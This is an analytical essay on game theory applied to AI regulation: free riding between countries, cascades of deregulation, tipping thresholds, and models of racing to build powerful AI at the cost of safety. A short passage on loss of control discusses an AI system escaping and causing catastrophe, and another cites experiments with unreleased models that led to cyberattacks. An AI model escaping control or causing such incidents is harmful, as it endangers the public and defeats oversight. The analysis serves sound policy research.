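Under total effort, each country would like the others to do the work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this temptation among AI developers and governments, who each benefit when others invest in safety but prefer that others bear the cost. In Varian's model, only the person who gains most from reliability relative to its cost makes any effort. If one person chooses first, they may commit to doing nothing and leave the other to do everything. The system can then be less reliable than if both had chosen at once, and it is never more reliable. A government could deregulate only because it expects more worried countries to make up the difference.

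The weakest-link rule leaves less room for free riding, because nobody can rely on someone else's extra effort. Hirshleifer found that, compared with summation, people under-provide a shared good much less under this rule and more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments where participants contributed one after another. The results strongly confirmed the predictions, which is evidence that people understand these incentives, although a government deciding on AI rules also faces competition that the theory leaves out.

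With a positive slope, the country that followed its rival from 0.6 to 0.4 would also follow it back to 0.6. In Varian's weakest-link case, many levels of effort can be an equilibrium if both people choose the same one, and the highest of these is best for both. If one person chooses first, they reach that level, because the first knows that the other will match it. That level can't exceed what the less concerned person wants. If two governments both want a strictness of at least 0.5, either would therefore have a reason to restore its rules first, but a government whose rival is content with 0.2 would gain little from leading.

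### Sorting the risks of AI

*Loss of control* of a very capable AI system is closest to the weakest-link case if one escape would be enough for a catastrophe. A country then gains less from its own precautions the more likely its lax rival's systems are to escape. But if carefully built systems could contain a careless one, a country's own safe AI would be worth most when its rival's was dangerous. The models of a race to superintelligence differed on the same point, which was whether the first such system could neutralise later ones.

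*Misuse of released weights* is a weakest-link risk for each separate ability, because an attacker needs only one model that can do the job. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that in June 2026 the American government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and then published its weights. Restricting another model does little to prevent attacks that K3 already makes possible. Restrictions on more advanced abilities remain useful until somebody releases a model that has those abilities, and The Decoder judged that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. A release abroad is therefore an argument for lifting only the restrictions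 on abilities that the released model has.

The total harm from accidents during AI development is more like the sum of what each country causes. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments by AI companies, involving unreleased models, that led to cyberattacks on firms such as Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. It also cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Australia's own rules still prevent the accidents its developers would have caused, even if attacks also come from abroad. Those attacks make the rules more valuable only if incidents make each other worse, for instance by overwhelming the people who have to respond.

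*Harm to consumers at home*, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, depends on the products sold there, including foreign ones. If imported products become less safe, checking them can prevent more harm. Strictness at home can then replace some of the strictness lost abroad, but not all of it, because a company that adapts a general-purpose model for hospitals may be unable to find flaws left by the model's developer.

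Safety research that everyone can use is close to a best-shot good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that certain safety advances give little competitive advantage while serving a common interest, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Other countries would have more reason to do this research themselves if the country doing most of it stopped, but no reason to change if a minor contributor stopped.

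The table lists the effect of a rival's deregulation on the value of a country's own effort, leaving competition aside.

| Kind of harm or benefit | Value of effort at home | Effect on *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, if one escape is enough | Falls | Raises it |
| Misuse of released weights | Falls for abilities already available | Raises it |
| Separate accidents | Unchanged, or rises if they compound | None, or lowers it |
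| Harm to consumers at home | Rises if local checks can replace foreign ones | Lowers it |
| Shared safety research | Rises if the rival was the main contributor | Lowers it |

Most AI laws cover several of these at once, so the best reply may be to loosen one part and tighten another. Suppose a country's rules for training powerful models have a slope of 0.5 and its rules for consumer products have a slope of −0.25, with the same values of *v* as before. After the rival's drop, it should loosen the training rules from 0.6 to 0.4 and tighten the product rules from 0.6 to 0.7. If the two count equally, its overall strictness falls only to 0.55. Someone who tracked only that average would conclude that the country had hardly reacted, although it had changed both sets of rules.

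### When a safety rule reduces someone else's effort

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives the clearest formal example of such a reaction in AI, though it models companies in one supply chain rather than countries. A *generalist* builds a general-purpose model, and a *specialist* adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue from the finished product.

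In the simplest version, the two firms choose only how much safety to add. Suppose revenue equals the product's final safety level, the firms split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to at least 0.49. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever level it starts from, so the generalist adds nothing and keeps its whole share of the revenue, 0.245. The specialist adds all 0.49 and is left with a profit of about 0.005, just enough to stay in the market. The product ends up slightly less safe than the two firms would have made it without the rule.

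Laufer and colleagues call this *backfiring*. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. They prove that in every game of this simple kind, some weak rule for the specialist will backfire, as long as each firm gets a share of the revenue. The result also holds for many games in which the firms invest in performance as well. A rule doesn't backfire if it applies only to the generalist, or if it sets the minimum above the level the firms would have reached on their own.

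Rules for both firms can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms would have liked to invest more together, but without rules that commit them to it, neither could trust the other to do its part.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the research on 20 July 2026. In *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, Yildirim (2026) quotes Benjamin Laufer as saying that a rule for the specialist alone lets the generalist "offload the safety burden". In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer writes that the model explores how one firm responds when a rule constrains another, and that it doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

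The result applies even less directly to governments. The two firms work on one product, so the specialist can make up for what the generalist leaves undone. Two countries usually have separate AI industries, and one can't repair the other's unsafe systems by being more careful with its own. There is also no regulator that can impose a minimum on both the United States and China.

The mechanism could still operate across borders when one country's developers supply models that another country's companies adapt. If the supplier's government drops its safety rules and the other government responds by tightening rules only for its own application companies, the developers may leave even more of the safety work to those companies. The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem by regulating providers of general-purpose models as well as companies that build applications with them.

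## How far does one deregulation spread?

When a country loosens its rules in response to a rival, it gives all the others, including that rival, a reason to adjust again. The simple model of strictness lets us follow these adjustments until they stop. In that model, a country's best response is *s* = *v* − *b*(1 − *m*), where *v* is the value of safety rules at home, *b* is the reaction slope and *m* is the average strictness of the other countries.

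### Three countries, round by round

Suppose countries A, B and C each have a *v* of 0.8, a *b* of 0.5 and a strictness of 0.6. None of them wants to change its strictness. Then a government that cares less about safety rules takes office in A, and A's *v* falls to 0.4. With the others still at 0.6, A's best strictness is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

B now faces A at 0.2 and C at 0.6, an average of 0.4, so its best response is 0.8 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. C's best response is also 0.5, by the same calculation. In each round of the table, every country responds to what the others did in the previous round.

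| Round | A | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.138 | 0.456 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.448 |
| End point | 0.12 | 0.44 |

A ends up looser than it first chose because 0.2 was its best strictness only while B and C stayed at 0.6. They eventually fall by 0.16, and A, with a slope of 0.5, falls by half as much. A's *v* hasn't changed since the first round, so its move from 0.2 to 0.12 doesn't mean that its government has lost still more interest in safety.

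A's first cut lowered the three countries' combined strictness by 0.4, and after all the countries have responded to one another, the total fall is 0.8. When all countries have the same slope *b* and no country's strictness reaches zero, the total fall equals the first cut multiplied by 1/(1 − *b*). A slope of 0.5 therefore doubles the first cut, and a slope of 0.8 would multiply it by five.

The replies also reduce A's gain. Under its new priorities, A would have had a payoff of −0.06 if it had stayed at 0.6, and dropping to 0.2 raises that to 0.02. Once the others have replied, A is left with about 0.007. A government that foresaw all this would stop at 0.15, which would keep B and C at 0.45, but its payoff would be only slightly higher. B and C lose nearly half of their payoff, from 0.18 to about 0.097, although their own priorities have not changed.

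*Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* (Golub, 2018) shows that the end point of such a process is a sum over chains of replies. B's first step down, of 0.1, is a direct reply to A. Its second, of 0.025, is a reply to C's reply to A. The third, of about 0.019, comes from chains with three links, such as B's reply to A's reply to C. Each extra link weakens a chain, so the later steps shrink and the sum is finite.

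### When one country does not follow

If C instead has a *v* of 0.5 and a *b* of −0.25, its strictness still starts at 0.6, but it tightens when others loosen. After A's cut, B goes to 0.5 as before, while C goes to 0.65. In the next round, B rises to about 0.51 because C is now stricter. In the table's third case, C keeps its rules at 0.6 whatever the others do.

| C's behaviour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
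| Loosens in reply | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Keeps its rules | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Tightens in reply | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

When one country doesn't follow, the others deregulate less, including the one that started it. Nearly three quarters of this effect on A and B comes from C staying where it is, and the rest from C tightening its rules. A government that wants to limit a cascade can therefore do much of this by leaving its laws alone, which is usually easier than passing stricter ones. But it can't return A to its original level, and A is still at 0.19 in the last row, because most of A's cut came from its own change of priorities and not from competition.

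### What makes a cascade settle

Both cascades settle because the countries react weakly enough to each other. One can check this for any group of countries by writing down how much each reacts to each of the others. When C tightens in reply, the reactions are as follows.

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A reacts** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **B reacts** | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **C reacts** | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |

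Each number is half the country's slope, because each of the other two countries makes up half of the average. The *eigenvalues* of such a table are the factors by which particular patterns of disturbance grow or shrink in each round. In the original example, all three countries have a slope of 0.5. If all three are 0.1 above their end points, they are all 0.05 above a round later, so the eigenvalue for this pattern is 0.5. If A is 0.1 too high, B is 0.1 too low and C is at its end point, then a round later A is 0.025 too low and B is 0.025 too high, so the eigenvalue is −0.25.

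A cascade settles if the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue is below one. In the original example this value is 0.5, so each round closes about half of the remaining distance. When C tightens in response, the value is only 0.25, and the cascade is almost over after three rounds.

If every country follows the average of the others, the largest eigenvalue equals the slope, however many countries there are, so Golub's result guarantees a single end point for any slope below one. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, prove a version that also covers groups in which some players follow and others do the opposite. If the largest eigenvalue is still below one after removing every minus sign from the table, the players reach the same end point even if they move one at a time or only part of the way towards their best response. This condition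 holds if no country reacts to the others by as much as one for one.

### Overshooting

Stronger reactions can keep a cascade going for ever. The classic example is a 1960 note by R. D. Theocharis on the theory of markets with a few sellers. Puu (2006), in *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem*, retells the argument and notes that the Swedish economist Tord Palander had made it about twenty years earlier.

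Several firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce, assuming that the others will repeat their last output. Suppose that the price falls to zero at a total output of 120 and that production costs nothing. A firm's most profitable output is then half the difference between 120 and the others' combined output. Outputs are therefore strategic substitutes, with a reaction of −½, meaning that a firm cuts its output by half a unit when the others' combined output rises by one. In the table, each firm starts two units above its equilibrium output, and all firms adjust at the same time.

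| | Equilibrium | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two firms** | 40 | 42 | 39 | 40.5 | 39.75 |
| **Three firms** | 30 | 32 | 28 | 32 | 28 |
| **Four firms** | 24 | 26 | 21 | 28.5 | 17.25 |

Two firms settle at the equilibrium, three cycle around it forever, and four move further and further away from it. The largest eigenvalue in absolute value is −(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* firms, which is −½ for two firms, −1 for three and −1½ for four. Each firm responds as cautiously in the four-firm market as in the two-firm market, but when there is too much output, all four firms cut back at once and their combined cut is far too large.

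The swings can't grow without limit, because output can't fall below zero. Four identical firms end in a cycle where they all produce 60 each in one period and nothing in the next. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* that firms replying simultaneously in markets of this kind always reach either an equilibrium or a two-period cycle, even if their costs differ. Puu shows that if the firms all notice a two-period cycle and adapt by responding to conditions two periods back, the cycle lengthens to four periods, and to eight if they adapt again.

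AI rules could overshoot in this way if each government made up whatever safety effort the others left out. Imagine three countries that each want a combined strictness of 1.8 and start at 0.6 each. If all three cut to 0.5 in the same year, each sees the other two supplying 1.0 and raises its own strictness to 0.8. Each then sees the others supplying 1.6 and drops to 0.2. Two rounds later they are alternating between full strictness and none. This requires each country to offset changes in the others' total effort one for one (a reaction of −1), which is much stronger than country C's reaction. It also requires that there be no competition pushing countries in the opposite direction.

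It also requires the governments to move at the same time, which is the assumption economists have objected to most. According to Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012), McManus and Quandt published a correction to Theocharis's results as early as 1961. Liu and colleagues credit Franklin Fisher with showing how much depends on the speed of adjustment. If the four firms in the table move only halfway to their best response each time, their output goes from 26 to 23.5, 24.125 and 23.97, and soon settles at 24. They also reach the equilibrium if they take turns moving all the way to their best response, because each firm then sees the others' corrections before making its own. Differences between players may help too. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors can make an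 equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions.

Real people seem not to overshoot as the theory predicts. *Stability of the Cournot process* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2002) reports an experiment on laboratory markets with four firms, where the firms' best replies to one another should have produced ever-larger swings. The experiment found no sign of this, and no difference from a market in which inertia should have kept the process stable. Governments are probably slower and less synchronised than laboratory participants, because a bill takes months or years to pass and ministers can watch other countries in the meantime. Endless swings in AI rules are therefore less of a worry than a slide that settles at a low level of regulation.

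However, Bayer and colleagues show that replies can cycle even when players take turns, if one player strongly follows a second and the second strongly does the opposite of the first. Suppose that two countries are at 0.6, that the first always matches the second, and that the second moves one for one in the opposite direction from the first. If the second tightens to 0.7, the first goes to 0.7 as well. The second then relaxes to 0.5, the first follows, and the second goes back to 0.7. If either country reacted a little more strongly, the swings would grow.

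When each country's choice is all-or-nothing, there may be no equilibrium. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) notes that games of strategic substitutes may have no equilibrium or more than one. For example, suppose three countries can each be either strict or lax, and B wants to be the opposite of A, C the opposite of B, and A the opposite of C. If A is strict, B will be lax and C strict, so A will want to be lax. If A is lax, B will be strict and C lax, so A will want to be strict.

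### What is certain when everyone follows

Much more is certain if all the countries' choices are strategic complements. Donald Topkis proved in 1979 that such games always have a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and Xavier Vives brought the theory into economics in the 1980s. If every country starts at full strictness and repeatedly chooses its best response to the others, strictness can only fall until it reaches the highest equilibrium, while if they all start at zero, it can only rise until it reaches the lowest.

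Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that in such games, which include an arms race, if something makes one or more players want to choose less, neither the highest nor the lowest equilibrium can rise. Usually both fall. So a push towards looser AI rules in one country can't make the others stricter in the end. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, add that whichever equilibrium the players start from, their replies to such a push lead to one at least as low. This is why A, B and C never moved up in the original example.

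These results hold even if governments don't always expect others to repeat their last move. Milgrom and Roberts call players who do expect this foolish, because their forecasts can be wrong repeatedly in a predictable way. They allow for many other ways of learning, and require only that players eventually stop making choices that nothing in their rivals' recent behaviour could justify. All of these players end up between the lowest and highest equilibrium, and if there is only one equilibrium, they reach it.

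Milgrom and Roberts also show that if every country gains when the others are stricter, all of them prefer the highest equilibrium. This is true of the three countries with a slope of 0.5. But a country that gains from the others' laxity, perhaps because it can sell products that their rules would have kept out, may prefer the lowest equilibrium, which is the worst for the rest.

The two equilibria can be very far apart, and then the theory gives little indication of where a cascade will stop. Suppose that three countries each have a *v* of 1.2 and a slope of 1.5. They are in equilibrium if all three are at 0, all at 0.6 or all at 1. If all three slip from 0.6 to 0.55, their next replies are 0.525 and then about 0.49. Because the slope is above one, the replies keep falling until they reach zero, and a small deregulation becomes a complete one.

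### Tipping

A government may ignore the first two countries that loosen their AI rules, then loosen its own when a third does. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) illustrates this kind of decision with a riot. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who have to join before that person does. If a crowd of 100 contains one person with each threshold from 0 to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the one with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first person.

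The same thing can happen with five AI powers. A power's threshold is the number of other powers that must have loosened their rules before it does.

| Thresholds | Average | Powers that loosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the second row, one government is slightly more reluctant than in the first, and four powers keep their rules as a result. In the third row, the reluctant government comes later in the sequence, so only two powers keep their rules. The powers in the last row are the most willing to deregulate, but none of them will go first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for a complete cascade. For every number *L* from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* members must have a threshold of *L* or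 less. The second row fails at *L* = 1, because only one power has a threshold of 1 or less.

Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. The two groups of five powers differ only in how one government would respond to its first deregulating rival, yet all five deregulate in one group and only one does in the other. A commentator would probably describe the first as a worldwide turn against AI safety, and might describe the second as one rogue government and four responsible ones.

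Large groups can be just as sensitive to small changes in their members' thresholds. Granovetter also considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is small, only about six people riot. Once it passes about 12.2, nearly 100 do, although the average threshold is the same.

The simple model counts all countries equally, which is unrealistic for AI. Granovetter also looks at crowds in which friends count twice as much as strangers. If the United States loosens first and the others count it as two countries, deregulation in the second row of the table no longer stops at one country. Both powers with a threshold of 2 loosen at once, and the rest follow.

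Macy and Evtushenko find that chance can make the outcome less fragile. In their model, people occasionally join too early or stay out too long, with an average error rate of about 3% in one version. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, because somebody eventually filled the gap where the cascade would have stopped. A little randomness could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first. These effects are stronger in larger groups, so they would be weaker among a handful of AI powers than in a crowd of 100. Still, a government could loosen its rules because of an election or a court ruling unrelated to its rivals, and four others might then follow.

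Stricter rules can also cascade. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Social Reinforcement*, describe how unleaded petrol spread from the United States to other countries after American industry had paid for the necessary changes to engines and refineries. Parts of Italy began selling it before the law required them to, because German tourists needed it for their cars. They also cite evidence that each country that ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, made others more likely to ratify. With petrol, the United States made the stricter standard cheaper for other countries to adopt. AI safety rules would spread similarly only if early adopters developed tests or safeguards that others could use at little cost.

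### Why the slide may not reverse

In the original three-country example, the damage is temporary. If a later election returns A's *v* to 0.8, A first tightens to 0.52, because the others are still at 0.44. B and C then tighten in response, and all three gradually return to 0.6, the only equilibrium.

In Granovetter's basic model, nobody who joins ever leaves, so deregulation can't be reversed. But if a power restores its rules whenever the number of other deregulated powers falls below its threshold, one reversal can spread to all of them. Suppose five powers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have all deregulated, and the power with a threshold of 0 then restores its rules for good. The power with a threshold of 4 now has only three deregulated rivals, so it restores its rules too. The power with a threshold of 3 then has only two, and so on until all five have restored their rules. Heal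 and Kunreuther find the same pattern in a game with ten players and evenly spaced thresholds, where one player can tip the whole group in either direction.

Now suppose that the thresholds are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The first power loosens its rules and the other four follow at once. If the first power then tightens again, each of the other four still has three loose rivals, which is more than enough to keep it loose. Even if three powers restore their rules, the other two stay loose because each still has one loose rival. The last power tightens only after the other four have, so reversing the spread takes four governments even though one started it.

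The order in which governments deregulated is therefore a clue to whether the deregulation can reverse. Governments that waited until several others had deregulated will stay deregulated only if many others do, so they are likely to regulate again early. Those that followed the first mover may stay deregulated as long as any other country does. The clue is imperfect, because a government that was willing to follow early may have acted late because its parliament was slow.

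Economists call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*. *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Romero, 2011) tested it with a weakest-link game, in which each member of a group chooses high or low effort. Everyone choosing high effort and everyone choosing low effort are both equilibria as long as the cost of effort is between 0 and 1. Romero changed the cost step by step and compared what groups did when it was exactly 0.5, so the payoffs were identical. Groups chose high effort 85% of the time when the cost had started low and risen to 0.5, but only 13% of the time when it had started high and fallen to 0.5.

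The experiment also suggests that a slide can be reversed. When Romero lowered the cost for a while and then put it back to 0.5, the share of groups choosing high effort rose from 13% to 69%. Van der Ploeg and Venables similarly argue in *Radical Climate Policies* that if an economy has both a high-emission and a low-emission equilibrium, moderate policies may fail to shift it, but a government can withdraw a radical policy once the shift has happened. For AI rules, this means that a push back towards strictness may have to be much larger than the deregulation that started the slide, though it need not be permanent. It also means that a deregulation intended to be temporary can have permanent effects abroad.

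*The Economics of Tipping Points* distinguishes hysteresis, where the old state returns only if conditions go back well beyond the original tipping point, from irreversibility, where it never returns. Repealing a law is at worst a case of hysteresis, since any parliament can pass it again. But some consequences of a slide are irreversible. If developers publish the weights of a dangerous model while the rules are loose, the model will still be in circulation even if all five powers later return to full strictness.

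## How do the number of rivals and a country's place in the race change its reply?

In the simple model of strictness, a country's rivals are interchangeable because only their average matters. In a race to build a powerful AI system first, a government also has to consider how many others could win and how close they are. A country with a long lead has time for precautions that a close competitor couldn't take without losing its chance of winning.

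### More contenders, less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be companies or countries, racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

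A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *η*, where *η* is *enmity*, or how much a team loses when a rival wins instead. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut adds danger only if the team would have won anyway, which is less likely when there are more teams. In equilibrium, each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ηn*), or full safety (*s* = 1) if that value is above 1.

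The table shows the risk of disaster when *μ* and *η* are both 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 50% | 67% |
| **3** | 67% | 75% |
| **5** | 80% | 83% |

In the right-hand column, the most capable team always wins, and it gives up only as much safety as it must to stay ahead of the second most capable. Its safety level is their capability gap divided by *η*. The average gap is a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth with five. Adding teams increases the danger here because it makes a close second more likely, but a team far behind the top two doesn't affect the leader's safety level.

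Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. If enmity (*η*) is 0.5 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams choose full safety, and the risk with three teams falls from 67% to 33%.

Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *η* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. But this happens only when capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 1, the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

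### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

There is also a critical number of firms above which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and that doom costs every firm 20. If two firms race carefully enough for AGI to be safe 80% of the time, winning is worth 8 − 4 = 4. If six firms race and AGI is safe only 60% of the time, winning is worth 6 − 8 = −2. But a firm that lets a rival win has an expected payoff of −8, so it still tries to win. Tan's suicide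 region has the same logic, but here the number of competitors determines whether the firms end up in it.

According to an article from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing heavily in it. They may also sincerely want regulation, since an industry-wide rule would let each slow down without falling behind.

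Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each can put more into both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make doom more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk of doom in an industry with two developers and lower it in one with ten.

Some of this applies to countries too. A disaster would hurt a government even if it had stayed out of the race, so it may choose to race even if the race is bad, because losing would be worse. The assumption of a fixed pool of resources fits countries less well, because a country that joins the race usually brings its own money, electricity and engineers. A government can also limit the number of firms through merger policy, or bind all of them with one law, but nobody can do either to the United States and China.

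*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is closer to a race between countries in one respect, because each new laboratory brings its own computing power. The model covers the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe when three laboratories race, a figure from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

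| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **3** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **4** | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures assume that the total danger is fixed and split among the laboratories, so each newcomer reduces the others' shares. If each newcomer adds danger instead, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

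Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, this depends on the number of competitors. When *N* laboratories are tied and one slows slightly, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory is worth without it. That multiple is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five.

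For small changes, the same condition works in reverse. If one of two laboratories speeds up a little, the other always follows. If one of four speeds up a little, the others follow only if the prize is more than eight times their other value. Otherwise, they slow down.

A laboratory that becomes less likely to win has less to lose from a catastrophe, so it is more willing to hurry. But hurrying helps a laboratory most when its chance of winning is 50%. When one of four laboratories pulls ahead, the others' chances fall further below 50%, so they gain less from hurrying. In a race between two equals, when one starts to pull ahead, the other still gains almost as much from hurrying as before, so it speeds up too.

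An extra contender can therefore make everyone less careful but also make each less likely to match a small deregulation. In the simple model, it lowers the starting level of strictness but can turn the reaction slope from positive to negative.

### What a close rival does to safety

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state's performance *k* is again its capability minus its safety level. State 1 wins with probability

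*P* = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

*Decisiveness*, *m*, measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, a state wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 10, and 99% if it is 50.

State 1 then chooses its safety level *s*₁ to get the highest value of

*s*₁*P* + (1 − *η*)*s*₂(1 − *P*).

The first part is the country's chance of a safe victory. The second is its rival's chance of a safe victory, which counts for less when the enmity between them is greater. Cutting safety increases *P* but makes a victory more dangerous.

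If two states know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*mη*), or full safety if this is above 1. With *η* at 0.9 and *m* at 10, they choose 0.22, so the race ends in disaster 78% of the time. If *m* is 5, they choose 0.44.

The next table keeps *η* at 0.9 and *m* at 10 and varies the gap in capability, which both states can see.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
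|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.22 | 0.22 | 50% | 78% |
| **0.5** | 0.53 | 0.18 | 81% | 53% |
| **1** | 0.99 | 0.21 | 90% | 9% |
| **1.5** | 1 | 0.20 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A state that learns its rival is close takes fewer precautions, because a small advantage could decide the race. If it learns that it is far ahead, it can use most of its lead to take precautions and still expect to win. The state that is behind barely changes its precautions, so the race becomes safer mainly because the leader becomes more careful and more likely to win.

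Decisiveness can grow as a technology matures, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942, the American government could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately, and it invested heavily in the project. Governments that think AI progress is predictable may likewise cut safety more readily than those that think it depends largely on luck, even if they have the same rivals.

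### When it is dangerous to know

Whether governments should reveal how capable their AI is depends on decisiveness (*m*). With *η* at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making both states' capabilities public is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own when *m* is above about 6, and safer when *m* is below that.

In a highly decisive race where states know each other's strength, the danger comes from close rivals. If each state knows only its own strength, the danger comes from weak states that cut corners in the hope of winning. In such a decisive race, a weak state wins only if its rival is weak too, which is less likely than two states being close. As decisiveness falls, cutting corners gains close rivals less, so they quickly become more careful if they know each other's strength. States that don't know their rivals' strength change their behaviour more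 slowly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States couldn't check this, assumed it was behind, and quickly built up its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, showed openly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States responded by speeding up its own satellite programme. These examples fit the model but hardly test it, since one could also say that the Americans simply sped up in both cases.

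The AI race is partly public, because anyone can compare released models. The best American and Chinese ones are only about three months apart, so this looks like the close public race that is most dangerous if decisiveness is high. But laboratories also keep stronger models to themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that a long delay before release lets a developer build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

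### When a laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different conclusion about close races because the states in their model can wait. A state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in each period it may learn enough to reach the next. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is perfectly safe. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

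A state that is behind has no weaker version of its AI to fall back on, so it must either gamble on the crude version it has or wait. Its choice depends mostly on the level of enmity multiplied by the chance that the crude version works. If the result is very low, neither state takes any risk. If it is moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up. If it is high, the laggard gambles at once. A race can become safer when the laggard catches up, because it can then compete using a version it understands.

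Stafford and colleagues compare the AI race to a running race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up. The danger comes from runners who are far enough behind to lose a fair race but close enough to win by cheating.

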